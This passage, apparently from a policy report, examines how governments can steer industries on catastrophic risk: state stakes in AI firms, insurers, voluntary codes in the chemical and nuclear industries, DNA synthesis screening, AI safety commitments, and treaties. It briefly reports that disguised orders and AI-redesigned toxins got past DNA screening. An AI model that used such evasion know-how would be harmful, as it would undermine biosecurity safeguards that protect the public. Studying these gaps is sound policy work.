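A government may already want what an industry wants, so the industry doesn't always have to persuade it. State-owned oil companies are the clearest example. The Saudi state and its investment fund own more than 95% of Saudi Aramco, and oil pays for much of the country's public spending. In October 2025, when members of the UN's shipping agency were due to decide on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year and won by 57 votes to 49. The United States, whose oil companies are private, also campaigned against the charge, so a government can come to share an industry's interests without owning its companies.

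Arms makers are often private, but many have one main customer. The US government accounted for about 73% of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024. Governments also depend on arms makers, since a government with few suppliers can't risk losing one. In January 2026, the US defence department announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket motor business, which would make the department a part-owner of its supplier. The demand for nuclear weapons comes from the government, so a framework that put pressure only on manufacturers would not address the cause. To do that, it would have to change what the government orders, usually by limiting a rival's weapons at the same time.

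Governments increasingly treat AI companies as national assets too. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the US government owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms, often in return for federal money that originally came without that condition. The Miami Herald counts investments in nearly a dozen companies since President Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples.

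The AI companies may welcome government stakes. An unnamed source told the Miami Herald that Altman had suggested them to the administration in early 2025. Fortune (2026) describes a voluntary plan in which AI companies would donate shares, perhaps 1% to 5%, to a public fund that could pay citizens directly. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) says this raises questions about regulatory conflicts. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026).

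A public fund that owns shares in a company loses money when a safety rule lowers the company's value. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, so a rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $5 billion. Governments already have a similar interest because they tax profits, and the US federal rate of 21% is much higher than 5%. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, including any firm that wins customers from the one the rule restrains, while the value of a stake depends on one company's share price. If the fund paid citizens directly, voters would also have a reason to oppose the rule.

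State ownership can also help, because a shareholder can demand information or change the board, but this depends on who controls the shares. An investigator should check whether the same ministry owns and regulates the company, and whether the government's position in negotiations matches the company's submissions. The ministry that collects the dividends should not write the safety rules. The tobacco guidelines already recommend this separation for state-owned cigarette makers.

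### Industries that gain from safety

Some industries lose money in a catastrophe without profiting from the activity that causes it. The standard example is reinsurers, which cover many of insurers' largest losses. Munich Re and Swiss Re have published reports on the risks of AI. Insurers can charge careless firms more, inspect them, and lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

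Insurers' financial interest in safety is limited to the losses their policies cover. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $5 trillion. One that excludes nuclear war from its policies would not save any money on claims by preventing it. Most contracts also last about a year, so a reinsurer can respond to a growing danger by raising its prices or leaving the market. Insurers also need some danger to remain, because without it nobody would buy insurance.

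The insurance industry also couldn't pay for a global catastrophe. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which has to cover every risk they insure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments act as insurers of last resort, but accepts that they couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

Compulsory insurance would therefore help only a little in the earlier example. If the firm had to buy $20 billion of cover and the insurer could see whether it took the precaution, taking it would lower the fair premium from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. The firm would also save $0.05 billion in its own expected liability, so it would save $0.15 billion in total by spending $1 billion. If the insurer couldn't observe the precaution, cover might make the firm more careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset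 requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same general conclusion about observation, and warns that such requirements can shut out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate.

Trout is more optimistic about insurers as a kind of regulator in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He cites nuclear power, where operators must share the cost of large claims. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though his argument should be judged on its merits.

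Other allies have similar limits. Airlines lose heavily in a pandemic, so they should support early detection. But they also lose from closed borders, so they may become opponents once an outbreak begins. Companies that sell safety equipment gain from any rule that requires it, whether or not the equipment works. A framework can use all these industries as sources of evidence and pressure, but none of them can substitute for the public.

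### Matching the remedy to the cause

Many firms have more than one reason to resist. Someone designing a remedy can test it by imagining one cause removed and asking whether the firm would then act safely. For example, the company with $1 trillion at stake would gain $4 billion overall from the $1 billion precaution. But if the precaution also delayed its product and lost it $5 billion in sales to a rival, the company would refuse. Making it liable would not be enough without a rule that also bound the rival.

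Shavell's 1986 paper reviews several remedies for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, including making parent companies liable, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Regulation is the most promising for global catastrophes because it acts before the harm occurs and doesn't depend on the firm's wealth. However, the regulator has to know which precautions work. A firm can also carry on an activity that is too dangerous even with those precautions, unless the regulator can refuse permission for it.

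| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy that could work | Remedy likely to fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on others | More care for customers than for strangers; lobbying for immunity | Liability, a tax on the risk, safety standards | Relying on customers to punish the firm |
| Assets too small to pay | Worst case far above assets and insurance; risky work in a poor subsidiary | Licences and safety rules in advance; liability for parent companies; insurance for smaller disasters | Higher damages after the event |
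| Rivals would gain | Willingness to accept a rule that binds everyone | One enforceable rule for all competitors, across borders if necessary; joint safety research | A pledge by one firm |
| Existing assets would lose value | Opposition concentrated among owners of newer plants | Phase-out dates, limited compensation, help with switching | Publicity, or a rule for new plants only |
| Disclosure would expose secrets or liability | Willingness to talk only under confidentiality or legal protection | Confidential inspection; limited protection for prompt reports | A general request for openness |

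## Working with industry through voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to do more for safety than the law requires. It can start within months, needs no treaty, and draws on industry knowledge that regulators often lack. But a company can usually break it without penalty, and a promise by one firm is unlikely to last if rivals gain from its restraint. Serious schemes are therefore designed to bring a whole industry under one code.

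Some people who work on catastrophic risk put more hope in such schemes than in governments. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe, and several saw the most promise outside government. One biotechnology expert hoped for new bodies just below the regulators that would connect them with scientists. Another interviewee pointed to codes of conduct and standards, and a third thought companies, development banks, pension funds and insurers made the real decisions.

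Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews show the range of views but not how common each one is. The interviewees' hope for working with industry may also come more from frustration with governments than from the record of industry schemes. More evidence is now available to test that hope than when the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020.

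### When a voluntary scheme can work

A voluntary scheme is most likely to work when the industry has few firms, the firms share a reputation, outsiders can see what each firm does, and a law is likely if the scheme fails. The number of firms and the threat of a law matter a great deal.

Suppose five equal firms face a 40% chance of a law that would cost each of them $200 million. A joint safety scheme would cost each firm $40 million and reduce the chance of the law to 10%, which would cut each firm's expected loss from the law by $60 million. But if one firm shirks while the others continue, the chance rises only to about 16%, so the shirker saves $40 million and adds just $12 million to its expected loss. It will keep its promise only if the others would notice and abandon the scheme, which would cost it the full $60 million. The others might do that in a group of five, but nobody in an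 association of 160 firms would end the scheme over one shirker. If the chance of a law had been only 5% at the start, the scheme could have saved each firm at most $10 million, and none would have joined.

The firms in this example adopt just enough safety measures to make the law less likely, and the law might have achieved more. A government can also give up its own supervision too early. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The Commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

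A shared reputation gives firms a reason to care about each other's conduct. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that codes emerged only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. However, a trade association can also protect that reputation by improving the industry's image without reducing the hazard.

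Visibility matters because membership can hide bad conduct. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two ways a scheme without penalties can fail. The worst firms may join to look like the best ones, and members may adopt the code on paper but not follow it. King and Lenox also set out the optimistic view that embarrassment in front of other executives, new habits and shared know-how can improve conduct without formal penalties. They tested both views on the chemical industry.

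### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. It began in Canada in 1985, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it at the end of the 1980s, when the industry was losing public support. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The programme has since spread to more than 50 countries.

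Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not the results they had to achieve. One required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

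King and Lenox used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covers years before and after the programme began. Their sample had 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants.

1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.
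2. They predicted what each plant would emit from its size and its branch of the industry, and recorded how far it was above or below the prediction.
3. They combined these differences into a score for each firm, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

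Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. They then improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could have reported its own progress truthfully but wrongly credited the programme for it.

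The study can't rule out every benefit. If the programme or the threat of regulation pushed all chemical firms to improve, a comparison of members with non-members would miss that improvement. Non-members did improve faster after 1990, while members improved at about their earlier pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

A later, less favourable study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. Firms that expect to pollute more may be keener to join, so the economists used information such as membership before the programme existed to separate its effect from the choice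 to take part. The size of the effect depends on the method. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, several versions of the analysis put the increase in air pollution, relative to output, at 7% to 9%.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they used a second method, matching members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' sites from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline over time. But PIRG did not compare members with other firms, so its count can't show whether the programme helped.

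The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its own staff and appears on the news, while routine emissions harm other people slowly. Voluntary rules seem to have worked best where companies already had their own reasons to act. This is only partly encouraging for catastrophic risk. A laboratory leak would resemble an explosion, but the years of slightly careless work before it would be as hard to see as emissions.

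The programme also appears to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up the programme. If membership reassures investors and the public but pollution does not fall, it weakens the pressure that made companies act.

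The association answered the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members needed certification from an outside auditor. This remedy fits King's own argument, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes need impartial checks as well as outside pressure.

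*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, and even a company with an excellent system can set modest targets.

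### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a study from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the institute as a private regulator that the industry pays for. Its first head was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record.

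Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations throughout its history. The institute now has 22 members, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). According to the institute's own account in that report, it has a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, many on loan from power companies, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

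About every two years, a team of staff and engineers from other companies inspects each plant. They judge it against standards that cover 15 areas, such as maintenance and training, and are often stricter than the law requires. The plant must correct the weaknesses they find, and the institute checks that it has. If a company doesn't respond, the institute goes to its chief executive, then to its board, and can then suspend its membership.

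Other executives add to the pressure. Around 2010, the institute's president met privately with the chief executives each year and revealed every plant's grade, from one to five. The head of a company with a grade of four had to explain it on the spot, and a five led to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage at the plants themselves, sees the institute's reports and has charged lower premiums for the best plants. It also required its customers to belong to the institute or arrange equally good oversight.

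The institute showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors had reported serious problems since 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The government regulator ordered the plant to close in 1987. When the owner proposed a plan to reopen it, the institute convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

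Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at one plant could threaten them all. According to King and Lenox's summary, Rees attributed the success to the small number of companies, government regulation that limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute must still ensure that the commission learns of any breach of federal rules that a company hasn't reported.

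The evidence of success is good but not conclusive. American plants now run at more than 93% of capacity, and workers' exposure to radiation is close to its lowest ever. However, every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and government rules became stricter at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised the institute for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether a body that the industry funds can be impartial. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from checking whether it is impartial.

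Other industries can't easily copy the nuclear industry's arrangement. Offshore oil companies, for example, use more varied technology, guard it from each other and work at many changing sites. Their main trade association also has a record of opposing stricter safety rules, whereas the nuclear institute doesn't lobby. AI companies resemble oil companies in most of these respects, although there are fewer of them at the frontier.

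### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members compare each gene a customer orders with the genes of dangerous pathogens, check who the customer is, and keep records. The consortium itself has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That estimate is old, and it doesn't cover short pieces of DNA, which a skilled person can join together, or desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

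Even if the estimate is right, 80% coverage gives much less than 80% of the protection that full coverage would, since an attacker needs only one careless seller. Partial coverage helps mainly against people who don't know which companies to avoid, or who need a large order quickly.

Screening also costs members money. Computers do most of it, but an expert has to review the doubtful matches while the customer waits. Suppose a company flags 2% of its orders and each review costs $100. Review then adds an average of $2 per order, or 1% of the price of a $200 order. If cheaper technology cuts that price to $20, review takes up 10% of it. A rival that skips review can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and most customers are honest scientists who gain nothing directly from the check.

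There is also doubt about how well the screening works. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, using simple tricks to disguise them, and received fragments from 36 of 38 suppliers. This suggests that some members, as well as non-members, filled the orders.

Voluntary cooperation has had one clear advantage over regulation in its speed. When researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them, they privately told the software's makers, several of whom had improved their products before the finding was published in 2025.

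Governments have moved slowly towards compulsory screening. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Two broader proposals followed. The European Commission included screening duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and in early 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to have the Commerce Department regulate sellers directly. Neither proposal was law when the Senate bill was introduced, so most screening was still voluntary. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, because their rivals would have to bear the same cost.

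### AI companies' promises since Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

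The deadline made it easy to check whether companies had published the frameworks they promised. By late 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Their quality is harder to judge. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 against 65 criteria, largely drawn from risk management in other industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. The low scores show how little the Seoul text required, but they don't prove that any company broke its word, because the criteria are stricter than the text.

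Vague wording also makes breaches hard to prove. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing detailed safety information at the same time. Google said it was keeping them. The signatories had promised transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their position.

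Before companies promised at Seoul not to build dangerous models, Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, saying it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on, and might let them set the pace. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular public reports on risk. It may still delay a model, but mainly when it believes it is ahead of its rivals and the danger is serious.

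Other companies had already reserved the right to weaken their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Critics see the change as proof that such promises don't bind. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision, and by 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The critics have a strong point about timing. A promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so a promise withdrawn as that time approaches is of very little use to the public.

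Anthropic's reasoning is nevertheless what one would expect of a company racing its rivals, and it would apply to any company that made the same promise alone. A conditional promise would be better. A company could commit to pause if named competitors did the same, and to accept inspections to verify that it had. It would lose little if they refused, and they could no longer use its conduct as an excuse. Such an agreement needs a way to check compliance to work, and the Seoul commitments didn't provide one.

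Some of the industry now accepts the need for outside verification. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check and compare safety commitments over time. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The report assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

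### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the two companies began to give outsiders closer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

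This goes well beyond anything in Responsible Care's early years, when companies assessed themselves. In one respect it is also better than the nuclear institute, which keeps its plant reports secret. But a bad report has weaker consequences for an AI company. A bad nuclear grade can raise a company's insurance bill, lead to executives losing their jobs and bring in a regulator, whereas a bad report on an AI company brings publicity and perhaps action by a government that already has a relevant law.

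Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have access by law, while METR needs Anthropic's permission, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism if it expects to need access again.

Redactions and delays are reasonable in principle, because a report might reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. Companies can also use them to hide an embarrassing result until after a product launch. They could reduce suspicion of this by publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each, and by accepting a fixed limit on delays. The agreement should also allow an assessor to say publicly that a company has refused it access or removed something important, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a report has been censored.

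### Five tests for a commitment

The record of these four industries suggests five tests that a designer can apply before accepting a promise in place of a rule.

A voluntary commitment should be measurable, meaning that two strangers with the same evidence would agree on whether the company had kept it. A promise to "screen every order above a stated length against a named database" meets this standard, unlike a promise to "reduce waste". The commitment should set deadlines for each step and for publishing the results. The verifiers must be people the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding, and they should test outcomes as well as paperwork. Breaking the commitment should leave a company worse off than keeping it, through insurance, lost customers or a regulator's attention. The scheme should cover the whole market, or at least every firm capable of causing the catastrophe.

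| Test | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | DNA consortium | Seoul AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | No, firms set their own targets | Yes, plants receive grades | Partly, the protocol says what to check | Partly, firms set their own limits |
| Dated | Yearly reports, no deadline for results | Inspections about every two years | Applies to each order | Frameworks due by February 2025 |
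| Verified | No, firms assessed themselves | Yes, by staff and engineers from other firms | Little public evidence | Only where firms admit outsiders |
| Costly to break | Hardly | Yes, through insurance, peers and the regulator | Possible loss of membership | Mostly bad publicity |
| Covers the market | Most output, but few of the firms | Every operator | About 80%, by its own estimate | 20 firms, without DeepSeek or Moonshot |

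The importance of each test depends on the hazard. Coverage matters most in DNA synthesis. It matters less for pollution, because the largest chemical firms could have made useful reductions on their own. Verification should come first for the most capable AI models, because a few companies hold nearly all the relevant information.

A voluntary commitment that fails some of the tests may still be worth having while a law is on its way, because it gives companies practice and shows regulators which measures are workable. But governments may treat it as a reason to wait. The scheme's designers can guard against this by setting a review date and a result that would trigger legislation, such as more than a tenth of sellers still shipping disguised test orders after two years. Companies would then know the consequences of failure, and the threat of a law would not depend on whether politicians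 were still interested.

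## Binding industry through contracts, trade rules and liability

A company that breaks a voluntary promise often loses only some goodwill. To bind companies more firmly, governments can inspect their plants, restrict their trade, withhold something they need until they sign a contract, or make them pay for the harm they cause. Each instrument relies on a different kind of pressure, so one that works on chemical makers may have little effect on a drug company or an AI developer.

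### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but a weapons maker can turn it into mustard gas. Banning such chemicals would damage industries unrelated to weapons, so the convention allows companies to make them, subject to inspection.

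1. Each company reports its output of listed chemicals to its own government once it passes a threshold. For phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics makers now use, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.
2. The government passes these declarations to the convention's inspectorate in The Hague.
3. The inspectorate chooses which plants to visit. A phosgene plant becomes eligible above 200 tonnes a year and gets five days' notice of a visit lasting up to a day. Plants that handle riskier ingredients, such as thiodiglycol, get 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to four days.
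4. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration. Confidentiality rules limit what they may take away or reveal.
5. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site there, with as little as 12 hours' warning. Only a three-quarters vote of the governing council can stop it.

American chemical companies helped shape these rules during the 1980s. They needed to repair their reputation because Iraq had made poison gas with materials and equipment from Western firms, and the Bhopal disaster had damaged public trust. In 1989, officials from more than 60 countries met industry representatives in Canberra, where the companies backed a ban. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants before they finished the text. Negotiators learned how long a visit takes and which records reveal whether chemicals have been diverted, and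 companies saw that inspectors could do the job without learning their recipes.

Companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention once it existed. Member countries had to stop trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. The main American chemical trade association estimated that its industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

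By July 2023, the member states had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. It is harder to judge how much the factory inspections contributed, because the stockpiles belonged to governments and a plant that makes no weapons looks the same whether or not inspections deterred it. The convention has failed to stop some governments. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in 2018 attackers used a nerve agent of Soviet design in the English city of Salisbury. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, probably because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the member that requested it.

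### The biological protocol that failed

Governments spent more than six years trying to give the Biological Weapons Convention a similar system. By spring 2001, the talks' chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required certain laboratories and plants to declare their work, opened a random selection of them to visits, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. In July, the United States rejected the text and said changes would not help. In December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up without a result.

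The American government gave three main reasons: the inspections wouldn't catch cheats, would expose the country's defences against biological attack, and would put companies' trade secrets at risk. The last was the drug industry's main complaint. Its American trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations of a specific suspicion under strict conditions but opposed routine visits.

Drug companies had more to fear from inspectors than chemical companies did. A drug maker's most valuable secret can be a microbe, which anyone who leaves with a few cells can grow, while a chemical maker's secrets are usually temperatures, pressures and catalysts that a visitor may never see. The drug industry also had an unhappy precedent in 1994, when Russian inspectors visited Pfizer sites in the United States under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States. British and other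 officials ran practice visits at biological plants and concluded that companies could protect their secrets, but the American industry never helped test and revise the rules the way chemical makers had.

Industry was still probably not the main cause of the failure. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Fighting a war with nerve agent takes tonnes of it, but bacteria can be grown from a single vial, so a threshold in tonnes is useless. A vaccine plant could also produce a biological agent, sterilise its tanks and return to normal work within days. The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a germ bomb and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax for defensive research. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls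 on biological equipment, but the exporting countries refused.

These objections would probably have led Washington to reject the protocol even if drug companies had said nothing. But industry's attitude did affect who defended each treaty. The large chemical industry urged doubtful senators to approve the chemical convention, while the biological protocol had no comparable ally.

Talks on verification resumed in 2023 in a working group set up by the convention's members the year before. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but governments have yet to agree on an inspection system. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help analysts spot suspicious purchases or research, but inspectors would still have to visit a site to find out what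 its tanks contained. Before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, negotiators could run trial visits with drug and biotechnology companies. The visits would at least show which company secrets inspections really threaten.

### Trade limits and substitutes for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The 1987 protocol required rich members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned them.

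Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members. These limits reduced the benefit of staying out, and reduced it further as more countries joined.

Suppose a country earns $50 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and switching to other chemicals would cost it $20 million a year. If protocol members buy a fifth of its exports, staying out costs it $10 million, so it stays out. If they buy three-fifths, staying out costs $30 million, so it joins. The two costs are equal when members buy 40%. Once the country joins, staying out becomes more expensive for the countries that sell to it. This is one reason it helped that the protocol's participation threshold required members that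 together accounted for most of the world's CFC consumption.

The threat of trade restrictions was believable because members gained by carrying it out. A country that had made its own manufacturers give up CFCs had reason to keep out cheaper goods from competitors that hadn't. South Korea, a big exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992. But trade restrictions alone didn't bring in every country. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay the added cost of switching.

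DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975, it promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak, and around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its search for substitutes. In 1986, it came out in favour of international limits. By then, it faced the prospect of an American law that would bind it but not its European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them all.

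DuPont still resisted a ban. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, an expert panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

People who see the decision as commercial point out that CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Substitutes would sell at much higher prices, and few competitors had the expertise to make them, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. This explains why DuPont could afford to change sides, but not why it did so within three weeks of refusing. The timing suggests that the new science and the earlier public promise also influenced the decision. People designing rules for an industry can't count on a leading producer having a profitable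 substitute, but they can look for one that does and offer it a rule that creates a market for that substitute.

Industry also took part in the protocol through technical panels that judged which uses of CFCs had workable substitutes. Many of the experts came from companies that used CFCs and had no reason to protect CFC sales. Panel members served as individuals and advised governments, which made the decisions. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime, credits the panels with much of the regime's speed. Companies sent good engineers to learn about alternatives, and together those engineers found options that no single firm or regulator knew about. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had told governments that they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards, but within a few years they were cleaning the boards with water or soldering them in ways that required no cleaning.

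The same arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Growers wanted to keep it, and experts on the panel disagreed about whether the alternatives were good enough. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept winning exemptions for another decade. Whether industry experts speed up or slow down a phase-out seems to depend on whether their employers want to find a substitute.

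The Montreal Protocol has ended about 99% of the production and use of the substances it controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Atmospheric measurements have helped expose factories that broke the rules. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

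### Influenza viruses in exchange for vaccines

Contracts for access rely on a company's need for something that governments control. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford or obtain in a pandemic. Indonesia's refusal threatened the work of vaccine makers, who need recent samples, and the world's ability to track the virus.

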